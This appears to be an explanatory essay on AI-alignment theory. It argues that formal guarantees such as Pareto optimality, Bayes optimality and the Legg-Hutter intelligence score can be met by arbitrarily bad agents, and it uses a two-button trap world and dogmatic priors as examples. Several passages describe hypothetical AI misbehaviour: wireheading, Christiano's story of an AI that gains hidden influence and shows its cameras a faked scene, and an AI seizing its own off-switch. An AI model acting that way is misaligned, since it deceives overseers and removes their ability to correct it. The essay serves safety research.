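# Formal guarantees that arbitrarily bad agents can still satisfy

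## What a formal guarantee says and how to test it

A formal guarantee is a proven mathematical statement about how an agent or a learning algorithm behaves. Machine-learning researchers use such guarantees to compare algorithms. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, researchers also use them to argue that an agent of a certain design is rational, competent or safe, because it provably is Pareto optimal, approaches the best possible performance, or makes forecasts that match the frequencies of events. The theorems are correct, but many of these properties are weaker than their names suggest, because agents that behave as badly as possible can also have them.

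### Agents, environments and value

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything it has seen so far. The *environment* is the rule that determines each observation and reward. It can be abstract. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the current step's number, and 0 otherwise.

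A policy stays the same even while the agent learns, because the learning is part of it. Cohen and colleagues note that the same policy can prescribe one kind of behaviour for the first hundred steps and another kind later. So an agent that does something ruinous at the first step and acts sensibly from then on has an ordinary policy, and any theorem about "all policies with this property" has to account for it.

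The *value* of a policy in an environment is the discounted reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward after $n$ earlier steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the total so that an agent earning 1 at every step has value 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight.

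A *trap* is a low-reward situation that the agent can never escape. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts the real world with video games, where an agent that loses just restarts and has little reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming an *ergodic* environment, roughly one in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse with other noise, but an algorithm designed for a world without traps can fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

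### The two-button world

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2019) describes about the smallest world that contains a trap. The agent has two actions, which we will call left and right. It gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it only takes left, but once it takes right, it gets 0 forever. We will lower the reward for left from 1 to 0.6 to leave room for worlds with higher rewards.

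Always pressing left has value 0.6, since the scaled sum of a constant reward is that constant. An agent that presses right at the first step has value 0. (In Kosoy's version the reward depends on the state the agent is in, and one payment arrives before the press takes effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that payment adds 0.006, which is still almost nothing.)

Kosoy pairs this world with its mirror image, in which the two actions are swapped. The table gives the values of five policies in both worlds, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

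| Policy | Two-button world | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Left at every step | 0.6 | 0 |
| Right at the first step, competent behaviour afterwards | 0 | 0.6 |
| Left for 10 steps, then right | 0.057 | 0 |
| Left for 500 steps, then right | 0.596 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for a button, then keep pressing it | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first press, so no agent can have a value above 0.3 in both. An agent that presses right first may have reasoned without error, but it has made a bet that loses everything in the two-button world. Suppose it then uses the best learning algorithm there is for every later step. It will earn 0.6 a step in the mirror image and nothing in the two-button world. This agent, whose first press is ruinous in the two-button world and who acts competently afterwards, is the test case for several of the guarantees that follow.

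### The four parts of a guarantee

To prove that an agent meets a guarantee is to place its policy in a set, namely the set of all policies that meet it. Someone who knows only that much cannot tell which member of the set the agent is. Write $G$ for the set and $\mu$ for the true environment. The guarantee by itself then secures a value of

$$\inf_{\pi \in G} V_\mu^\pi,$$

the value of the worst policy in the set, and nothing above it. One may object that nobody would build the worst member. Quite possibly nobody would, but then the reassurance comes from a claim about how people build agents, or about what training tends to produce, and that claim needs evidence of its own.

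Which policies belong to the set depends on four choices:

1. what the guarantee measures, such as value, total reward or the number of errors;
2. the *comparator*, which is what it measures the agent against;
3. the class of environments in which it has to hold;
4. when it has to hold, or how often, or with what probability.

Leike's thesis lists eight notions of optimality, and one of them, "probably approximately correct", illustrates all four parts of a guarantee. For given tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is some step after which, with probability greater than $1-\delta$, the agent's value stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value. The measure is value, the comparator is the best policy for the true environment, the class is whatever set of environments the theorem specifies, and the condition must hold at every step after a certain one, with high probability. Changing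 any of these parts changes which policies satisfy the guarantee.

The first part of a guarantee to examine is its measure. Reward is a proxy for what people care about, and the two can differ. An agent that can alter its own hardware and software might set its reward to the maximum and leave it there, a failure known as wireheading, which Leike's thesis counts among the obstacles to strong AI. Such an agent would score very well on any measure that consists of reward. In the two-button world, we assume that only reward matters, so that we can examine the other parts of the guarantee without having to account for wireheading.

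The comparator can be the best policy for someone who already knows the environment, the best fixed action, or a *mentor*, which is a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask what to do. The comparator also has a starting point. In the probably-approximately-correct guarantee, it starts from the history that the agent has already produced, so once the agent has pressed right, the comparator is also in the trap and earns 0. A comparator that had started at the first step would still be earning 0.6. Cohen and colleagues accept, for a related guarantee, that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally.

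A theorem can easily guarantee 0.6 if the class contains only the two-button world, but no more than 0.3 in both worlds if the class also contains the mirror image. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains that no regret bound is possible for the class of all computable environments, because it contains many such pairs. *Regret* is how much more the comparator would have earned than the agent did. A theorist who wants a result for a world with traps can shrink the class until the traps are gone, bring in outside knowledge (in Kosoy's 2019 paper, an adviser who never enters traps), or keep the large class and demand less of the agent. Guarantees that terrible agents can satisfy usually come from the last approach.

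Pressing right once is enough to cause the disaster, so it matters when a guarantee applies. An agent that presses left 500 times and then right has a starting value of 0.596, because discounting reduces the disaster's effect on that value to almost nothing. A guarantee about value at the first step barely separates this agent from one that never presses right, while a guarantee that covers every step excludes it. A guarantee that applies only from some later step does not prevent the agent from pressing right before then. A guarantee that allows a small number of mistakes also allows that single press.

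### Trivial, permissive and vacuous

A *trivial guarantee* is one that every policy meets, so knowing that an agent meets it gives us no information about the agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call Pareto optimality trivial in the class of all computable environments because every policy is Pareto optimal there.

A *permissive guarantee* is harder to spot because some policies fail it, even though some arbitrarily bad policy still meets it. One example is the property that, from the second step on, no policy could do better than the agent does from its current position. In the two-button world, the agent that presses left ten times and then right has value 0.057 and fails, because at the second step it could still have gone on collecting 0.6 forever. The agent that presses right immediately has value 0 but passes, because by the second step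 it can no longer earn anything.

A *numerically vacuous bound* is no tighter than what holds anyway, like an error rate of at most 100%, though the same theorem may become informative with more data or a longer horizon. For example, Kosoy's own theorem keeps the regret of a learner with a suitable adviser below $C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\Xi$ grows with the number of worlds the learner considers possible and $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For the two-button world and its mirror image, with an adviser who takes the best action more than half the time, $\Xi$ is about 3.65. If we set $C$ to 1 for illustration, the bound is about 1.15 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which is vacuous because no agent in either world can lose more than 0.6. When $\gamma = 0.9999$, the bound is about 0.37, which rules out losses between 0.37 and 0.6.

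A weak guarantee can still be useful. A condition is *necessary* for good behaviour if every good agent meets it, and *sufficient* if every agent that meets it is good. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter presented Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. A necessary condition can rule out agents, provided that some agents fail it. The property about the second step is such a condition. Always pressing left has it, so an agent without it is certainly not optimal. It is a mistake to cite a necessary condition as a reason to trust an agent that meets it, because only a sufficient condition gives such a reason.

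### Building the worst agent

To test whether a guarantee is sufficient for good behaviour, one can hold its four parts fixed and try to build the worst agent that still meets it. If this agent has a value near 0 in some environment of the class where another policy would have done well, the guarantee does not suffice there, and tracing how the agent met it shows which of the four parts allowed the failure. Failing to think of such an agent does not show that the guarantee suffices, but a proof that none exists does, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

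Some losses are unavoidable. If the class contains both the two-button world and its mirror image, every agent does badly in at least one of them, so no guarantee over that class can pass the test unless the agent has information about which world it is in. The assumption that it has this information should be stated explicitly.

The test adapts a method that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes using in his own work. He alternates between proposing an algorithm for training AI and looking for a plausible story in which the algorithm produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. In one example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show after an action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly. In the failure story, the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do.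 The search then finds a plan that gains influence in ways the raters can't see and uses that influence to show the cameras a fake scene more attractive than any real future. Christiano thought this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. The story contradicted nothing he knew, and that was enough for him to look for another algorithm.

His stories have to be plausible, and he revises those that turn out to be incoherent, such as one in which an AI would have to simulate the computer it runs on in low-level physical detail. The worst agent for a guarantee only has to satisfy a definition. The verdict is therefore firmer, because it can be proved, but also narrower, because a bad agent that nobody would build can expose a gap in an argument without showing that any real system will fail that way.

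Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), distinguishes two research strategies. The more popular one starts with an algorithm that might scale up to very capable AI and tries to make it safe. Kosoy starts with *desiderata*, precise criteria such that any algorithm meeting them would be safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. A desideratum is meant to be a sufficient condition for safety, so a permissive guarantee fails as a desideratum. The proofs Kosoy has in mind concern performance, and the choice of objective makes them proofs of safety. In Byrnes's deliberately silly example, the objective is to avoid killing anyone, so an algorithm with a provably good score will not kill many people.

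In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects such a proof to make the problem smaller, but not to bring certainty. One would have to become confident in the assumptions of a model, instead of checking a series of heuristic steps, each of which may be wrong or conceal an assumption. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not help a user whose password is a birthday.

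Byrnes doubts that proofs about performance can establish safety indirectly. In the argument he has in mind, an AI would score badly on a well-chosen objective if it seized control of its own off-switch. A regret bound shows that the AI scores well, so it will leave the switch alone. Byrnes suspects that, for algorithms capable enough to matter, nobody will prove the regret bound without first tackling deception, off-switches and similar problems directly. His doubt is about whether the guarantee can be obtained, which is a separate question from whether it would be worth having. Finding a ruinous agent that satisfies the guarantee would show that it isn't, and this can be done before anyone attempts the proof.

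## Pareto optimality: why every agent can have it

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. In symbols, $\pi$ is Pareto optimal in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if there is no policy $\tilde\pi$ with

$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \ge V_\nu^{\pi}\ \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M} \quad\text{and}\quad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi} > V_\rho^{\pi}\ \text{ for some } \rho \in \mathcal{M}.$$

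A policy $\tilde\pi$ that meets both conditions *dominates* $\pi$. Measured by value from the first step, $\tilde\pi$ never does worse than $\pi$. If such a policy exists, nobody has a reward-based reason to prefer $\pi$, whatever they believe about which environment is the real one.

### Hutter's proof for AIXI

AIXI is an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible and lists Pareto optimality among its properties.

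The proof, which Hutter had published the year before, takes a few lines. Let $w_\nu > 0$ be the weight that the agent gives to environment $\nu$ before it has seen anything. These weights are the agent's *prior*. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average

$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

and AIXI's policy makes this average as large as possible by definition. Suppose some rival dominated AIXI. Every term of the rival's sum would be at least as large as AIXI's, and one would be larger, so the rival would have a higher average. That is a contradiction.

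The argument holds for any class of environments and any positive weights. For example, an agent whose class contains only the two-button world and its mirror image might give them weights of 0.001 and 0.999. It presses right because it expects a value of 0.5994 from doing so. In the two-button world it gets 0, but it is still Pareto optimal by Hutter's proof.

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter again presents Pareto optimality only as a minimal demand. He concedes that in practice one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many. He also proved a stricter property, balanced Pareto optimality, which uses the prior to weigh such gains against losses.

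### A world in favour of every policy

Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by taking any policy and any rival that does better in some environment, then constructing another environment in which the rival does worse.

Let $\pi$ be any policy, however bad. If another policy earns more than $\pi$ in some environment, then there is a history (a finite record of actions, observations and rewards) that both policies could produce and after which they choose different actions. Let $m$ be the number of steps in this history. The new environment $\mu$ replays the history's observations and rewards for the first $m$ steps. From then on, every reward is 1 if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 otherwise.

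Both policies collect the same rewards during the replay. From then on $\pi$ earns 1 at every step and the rival earns nothing, so

$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = (1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^m + \gamma^{m+1} + \cdots\right) = \gamma^m > 0.$$

The rival does worse in $\mu$ and therefore does not dominate $\pi$. It remains to check that $\mu$ belongs to the class. It does, even if no program can compute $\pi$ itself, because a program for $\mu$ only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call these worlds "buddy environments". A policy generally needs many of them, since rivals can depart from it at different points, and the class of all computable environments contains them all. (The proof treats policies that don't randomise. For those that do, the reward can go to an action that $\pi$ takes more often than the rival.)

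Suppose an agent presses right at the first step of the two-button world. Always pressing left does better there, with value 0.6. Because the two policies differ at the first step, the buddy environment has no shared history to replay. It gives a reward of 1 forever after a first press of right and 0 forever after a first press of left, so the agent that presses right has value 1 in it, while always pressing left has value 0.

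An even worse agent presses right once and then left forever. It earns nothing in the two-button world and a single reward, worth 0.006, in the mirror image. Always pressing right also earns nothing in the first world, but it earns 0.6 in the second. It still doesn't Pareto dominate the worse agent, because the two policies differ after the first step. A buddy environment can give the same reward for that step, then 1 forever for left and 0 forever for right. There the worse agent has value 0.996, and always pressing right has value 0.006. The theorem also covers an agent that minimises expected reward under AIXI's own mixture, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI to its exact opposite.

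The definition allows this because it ignores how many environments a rival does better in, how much better it does, and how plausible those environments are. A rival that gains 0.6 in each of a million environments but loses a billionth in another doesn't dominate the agent.

Restricting the class to simple environments does not help much. As Leike and Hutter point out, each buddy environment is a finite-state *partially observable Markov decision process*: it has finitely many internal states, which the agent may be unable to see, and the next state depends only on the current one and the action. With an $m$-step replay, $m+3$ states are enough: one for each replayed step, one for the decision, and one each for permanent reward and permanent failure. The buddy environment for the right-pressing agent has three states. Pareto optimality is trivial in any class that contains all of these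 environments.

The difference in rewards doesn't have to last forever either. Suppose a world gives a reward of 1 for the defended action at the crucial step, 0 for any other action, and 0.5 at every later step whatever the agent does. The rival then loses by only $(1-\gamma)\gamma^m$, which is 0.01 for a disagreement at the first step with $\gamma = 0.99$, but that is enough to stop it from dominating.

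Hutter had made a related observation that every search and optimisation algorithm is Pareto optimal. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all search algorithms perform equally well on a uniform average over all problems. If one algorithm beats another on some problem, it must do worse than the other on a different problem.

### The same weakness in statistics and economics

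Pareto optimality is closely related to *admissibility* in statistics. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. It is admissible if no other estimator has an expected error that is at least as low for every possible value of the quantity and lower for at least one.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its chance $p$ of landing heads. The usual estimator reports the share of heads, and its mean squared error is $p(1-p)/100$. A second estimator ignores the tosses and always reports 0.7, so its mean squared error is $(p-0.7)^2$. If $p$ is 0.2, the errors are 0.0016 and 0.25, so the second estimator's error is more than 150 times as large.

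Yet the constant estimator is admissible. Its error is 0 when $p = 0.7$, so any estimator that is never worse must also have error 0 there. Every sequence of 100 tosses can occur when $p = 0.7$, so that estimator must give 0.7 after every sequence, which makes it the same as the constant estimator. The coin with $p = 0.7$ is the analogue of a buddy environment.

Admissibility is a weak requirement, but it does rule out some methods. Always reporting 1.5 is inadmissible, since reporting 1 is closer to every possible $p$. More surprisingly, admissibility also rules out a method that most people would consider sensible. Suppose someone measures three or more unknown quantities, with independent bell-shaped noise of the same known size, and uses the measurements themselves as the estimate. Charles Stein proved that this estimate is inadmissible, because a rule that pulls the measurements towards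 a fixed point in the right way has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true quantities are. A constant guess that ignores the measurements is admissible in the same problem. These results are a good reason to consider Stein's alternative, but not to use the constant guess.

The term "Pareto optimal" comes from economics, where people take the place of environments. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a society is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, recalls the economist Amartya Sen saying in a seminar: "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." Kanbur gives the example of transferring one dollar from a billionaire to a pauper, which is not a Pareto improvement because the billionaire loses a dollar.

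The triviality theorem has a counterpart in economics. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) argues that, outside extreme cases, every real state of the world is Pareto optimal. Kanbur similarly complains that, in practice, almost every policy intervention leaves at least one person worse off.

Kanbur nevertheless partly returned to the idea of a Pareto improvement. Suppose a reform raises one poor person's income by 100 and lowers another's by 30, reducing total poverty by 70. A redesigned reform that gives each of them 30 reduces total poverty by only 60. Kanbur prefers the second because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss.

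Refusing to trade one person's loss for another's gain is reasonable because all the people exist. The same rule works badly for environments, because only one of them is real. A loss in a buddy environment that nobody will ever enter harms no one, so it shouldn't rule out a large gain in the real environment. But the agent doesn't know which environment is real, so any trade between them needs weights, and someone has to justify those weights.

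### Where the property excludes something

Pareto optimality rules out more policies in a small, fixed class. The table shows which policies are Pareto optimal in three classes, again with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Policy | Two-button world only | With its mirror image | All computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at every step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left for 500 steps, then right | No | No | Yes |
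| Right at the first step, competent behaviour afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right once, then left forever | No | No | Yes |

With one environment in the class, Pareto optimal means optimal, so a Pareto optimal agent earns the full 0.6. Adding the mirror image makes the right-pressing agent Pareto optimal too, because another agent can match its 0.6 there only by also pressing right first. Pareto optimality still excludes agents that give up reward in one environment without gaining any in another. An agent that presses left 500 times and then right gives up 0.004 in the two-button world and gains nothing in the mirror image, so it is not Pareto optimal, even though it earns far more in the two-button world than the right-pressing agent.

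Pareto optimality usually gets weaker as the class of environments grows, while most guarantees get stronger. Each new environment gives a bad policy another chance to beat its rivals, and can disqualify a policy only if some rival had tied with it in all the old ones. The same definition applies to learning algorithms in games, with possible opponents in place of environments.

Another case is the prediction setting that Hutter studies, in which a predictor assigns probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence it cannot influence. One measure of its error is the squared distance between its probabilities and the true ones. Suppose the symbols are the colours shown by a die, black or white, and the chance of black is either 1/3 or 2/3. Predicting black with probability 0.9 is not Pareto optimal, because predicting it with probability 2/3 gives a smaller error under both hypotheses. Every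 prediction between 1/3 and 2/3 is Pareto optimal, because moving closer to one hypothesis means moving away from the other. The squared distance of a Pareto-optimal prediction is therefore at most 0.222, while a predictor certain of white could have a distance of 0.889.

Hutter proves that the Bayesian mixture is *uniquely* Pareto optimal under this measure. Write $z$ for the mixture's probabilities, $r$ for a rival's, and $w_\nu$ for the current weight of hypothesis $\nu$. Then

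$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(\lVert \nu - r\rVert^2 - \lVert \nu - z\rVert^2\right) = \lVert r - z\rVert^2.$$

If the rival does at least as well under every hypothesis, the left side can't be positive, so $r$ must equal $z$. This means no other predictor can match the mixture under every hypothesis. Other predictors can still be Pareto optimal, and a mixture with different weights is one example.

The result depends on the measure. Hutter notes that the mixture can fail to be Pareto optimal if the error is the sum of absolute differences. For example, take three symbols and three hypotheses, with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The mixture predicts (0.37, 0.30, 0.33). Compare it with a rival that predicts (0.3, 0.3, 0.4):

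| True hypothesis | Mixture, squared | Rival, squared | Mixture, absolute | Rival, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.146 | 0.080 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error the rival dominates the mixture. Under squared error it does not.

An environment can reward any action, however foolish, but a prediction scores well only if it is close to the true probabilities. With only two hypotheses about the die, a prediction of 0.9 scores no better than 2/3 under either. If the class contains every computable source of symbols, however, one of them produces black with probability 0.9, and a predictor that always gives black that probability is perfect for that source. In that class every predictor is Pareto optimal under squared error, including those that never learn from the data.

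## Bayes optimality and universal intelligence scores

Unlike Pareto optimality, *Bayes optimality* weights each environment by its plausibility. An agent is Bayes-optimal if, after every history, it takes the action with the highest expected value under its own prior, updated on what it has seen. From the first step, its policy maximises $V_\xi^\pi$, the weighted average from Hutter's proof, where $\xi$ is the mixture of all the environments. Hutter's balanced Pareto optimality expresses the same condition as $\sum_\nu w_\nu (V_\nu^\pi - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}) \ge 0$ for every rival $\tilde\pi$, so the agent's weighted gains over the rival must at least equal its weighted losses.

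How well such an agent does in the true environment $\mu$ depends on the weight of $\mu$. Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible value in $\mu$ by some amount $d$. Switching to the best policy for $\mu$ would gain it $w_\mu d$ on average, and could cost it at most $1 - w_\mu$ in the other environments. A Bayes-optimal agent has nothing to gain by switching, so

$$d \le \frac{1-w_\mu}{w_\mu}.$$

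If the true environment has weight 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.11. If it has weight 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 1, which rules nothing out. AIXI spreads its weight over every computable environment, so the true one nearly always has weight 0.5 or less.

### Changing the machine

AIXI's prior comes from a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other. An environment gets weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on that machine, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets 1/1024. But this length depends on the choice of machine, just as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language.

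Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much a string's probability can depend on the choice of universal machine. If $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses, a random program on an ordinary machine prints $s$ with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its input is 0, and otherwise removes a leading 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is still universal, but it gives $s$ a probability of more than 1/2.

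For prediction, the damage has a limit. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the standard argument. If machine $U$ can imitate machine $M$ after reading a prefix of $\ell$ bits, then the probabilities they give to any sequence $x$ satisfy

$$P_U(x) \ge 2^{-\ell} P_M(x).$$

Suppose a predictor loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when an event to which it gave probability $p$ occurs. Then the predictor based on $U$ loses at most $\ell$ more bits in total than the one based on $M$, however long the sequence is. Müller's strange machine can imitate the ordinary one with a one-bit prefix, so a predictor that uses it loses at most one extra bit. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists in this field therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for all universal machines. Young points out that $\ell$, though constant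 for any given pair of machines, can be arbitrarily large.

There is no such limit for action. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so its mistakes reduce the weight of the hypotheses that led to them. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior leads it to avoid an action, it may never get the observations that would correct the prior.

### The dogmatic prior

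Leike and Hutter turn this difference into a theorem. They choose any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds extra weight to one threatening environment:

1. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, the threatening environment produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$, with the same probabilities.
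2. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. The new prior gives the threatening environment a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$.

Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or about 99.01% and 0.99% when rescaled to add up to 1. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent is still an AIXI.

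Evidence shifts weight between two hypotheses only if they gave it different probabilities. While the agent follows $\pi$, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture agree about everything, so their weights stay at 100 to 1 even after a million steps. Only a departure from $\pi$ could tell them apart. Even if the ordinary mixture promised the maximum reward for departing, the agent would expect at most

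$$0.9901 \times 0 + 0.0099 \times 1 = 0.0099.$$

The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

For example, suppose the ordinary mixture contains only a harmless world in which left gives a reward of 0.1 per step, right gives 1, and the agent can switch buttons at any time. An agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of left expects 0.1 from pressing left forever and 0.0099 from pressing right, so it presses left forever. Avoiding right would be justified in a version of the two-button world where left also gives 0.1, and the agent can never distinguish that version from the harmless one by pressing left.

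The prior can also lead an agent into a trap. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on the two-button world and its mirror image, so both buttons are worth 0.3. If we add a dogmatic prior in favour of the right button, that button is still worth 0.3 but the left one is worth only 0.003. In the two-button world, this agent presses right and never earns anything.

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, AIXI's value is as close as we like to that of $\pi$ in every environment. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the discount weight. Only finitely many histories can occur in those steps, so we can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the value the agent could expect from $\pi$ after every one of them. AIXI then follows $\pi$ for at least 459 steps, and the two policies' values differ by at most 0.01. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is the only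 Bayes-optimal behaviour under some prior.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. The chosen policy gets every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does the same, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward still predicts well, because it has no future rewards to lose.

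The threat depends on AIXI's class of environments including some with traps. If the agent considers only ergodic environments whose next state depends just on the current state and action, and if it looks further and further ahead over time, it learns to act optimally from any prior that gives every such environment positive weight.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents that live for a fixed number of steps $m$. With two possible actions, the machine that defines the prior reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and swaps the agent's action at step $k$ if the $k$th bit is 1. All strings of extra bits have the same weight, so each action is equally likely to be kept or swapped. Every policy therefore has the same expected value, which makes every policy Bayes optimal. The prior depends on $m$, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than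 that.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the weighted sum of values into a measure of intelligence. They gave an early statement of it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and a fuller one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal score is

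$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

with more weight on environments that have shorter descriptions. The score lies between 0 and 1. No agent can reach either end, because the class includes one world that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same weights as the score does, since both maximise the same sum.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure, though not literally, to formally ground the idea of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. It states that other agents may get more reward than AIXI in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

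A different machine can reverse the ranking. For example, a machine could give weight 0.999 to a world where pressing right first earns 1 forever and pressing left first earns 0 forever. Always pressing left would then score below 0.001, while pressing right once and then left forever would score above 0.999, even though it earns nothing in the two-button world. No deterministic policy would score between these values, because the first press fixes the reward in the heavily weighted world.

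Leike and Hutter prove three general results of this kind:

| Held fixed | Free to choose | What the choice can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The scale | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores as close as we like to the minimum |
| AIXI | The scale | AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while the best agent scores at least $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Any computable policy | The scale | The policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum |

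The first result comes from giving AIXI a dogmatic prior in favour of a computable policy whose score is near the minimum. The second comes from putting almost all the prior weight on a world that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. The third comes from using a dogmatic prior to measure intelligence, so that even a policy of doing nothing can score near the maximum.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need more. This makes the choice of machine more important, because the machine determines which environments have short descriptions.

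### Looking for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, a view Shane Legg and Joel Veness take in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, but they expected a simple, natural machine to give sensible results. They tested this by running several agents in random environments, which they generated by sampling programs from one simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. It was the first and only reference machine they had tried, so it is less likely to have been a lucky exception. The experiment supports using that machine to compare agents of that kind, but it can't show which machine is correct, because Legg and Veness had to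 judge the scores by their own expectations.

Müller looked for a mathematical way to identify a natural machine. The strange machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one, so unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller imagined a universal machine that reads random bits, each of which can change which machine it imitates. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent imitating each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

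The walk has no stable distribution. Müller constructed an endless sequence of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the sequence may never leave it. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but relabelling the outputs of all the machines in a set produces another set that is just as good. Müller expects every other attempt to run into the same ambiguity.

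A simpler proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with short programs. Leike and Hutter, and Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calculate upper bounds on these lengths for their bad priors:

| Prior | Bits the bad machine needs to imitate the reference machine | What the reference machine needs to imitate the bad one, besides a fixed overhead |
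|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | A description of the number 1,000 |
| Dogmatic, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 7 | Descriptions of the policy and of $\varepsilon$ |
| Gödel | 0 | A description of a system of arithmetic |

The requirement could exclude the indifference prior when the lifetime is long. It does little against a dogmatic prior that favours a simple policy, because "always press left" has a very short description. The Gödel prior affects a computable approximation of AIXI that runs a program only after proving that the program doesn't overstate its own value. This prior's machine behaves exactly like the reference machine, but the agent's system of arithmetic can't prove this, so no program passes the check and the agent can't act. Leike and Hutter point out that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to choose the reference machine.

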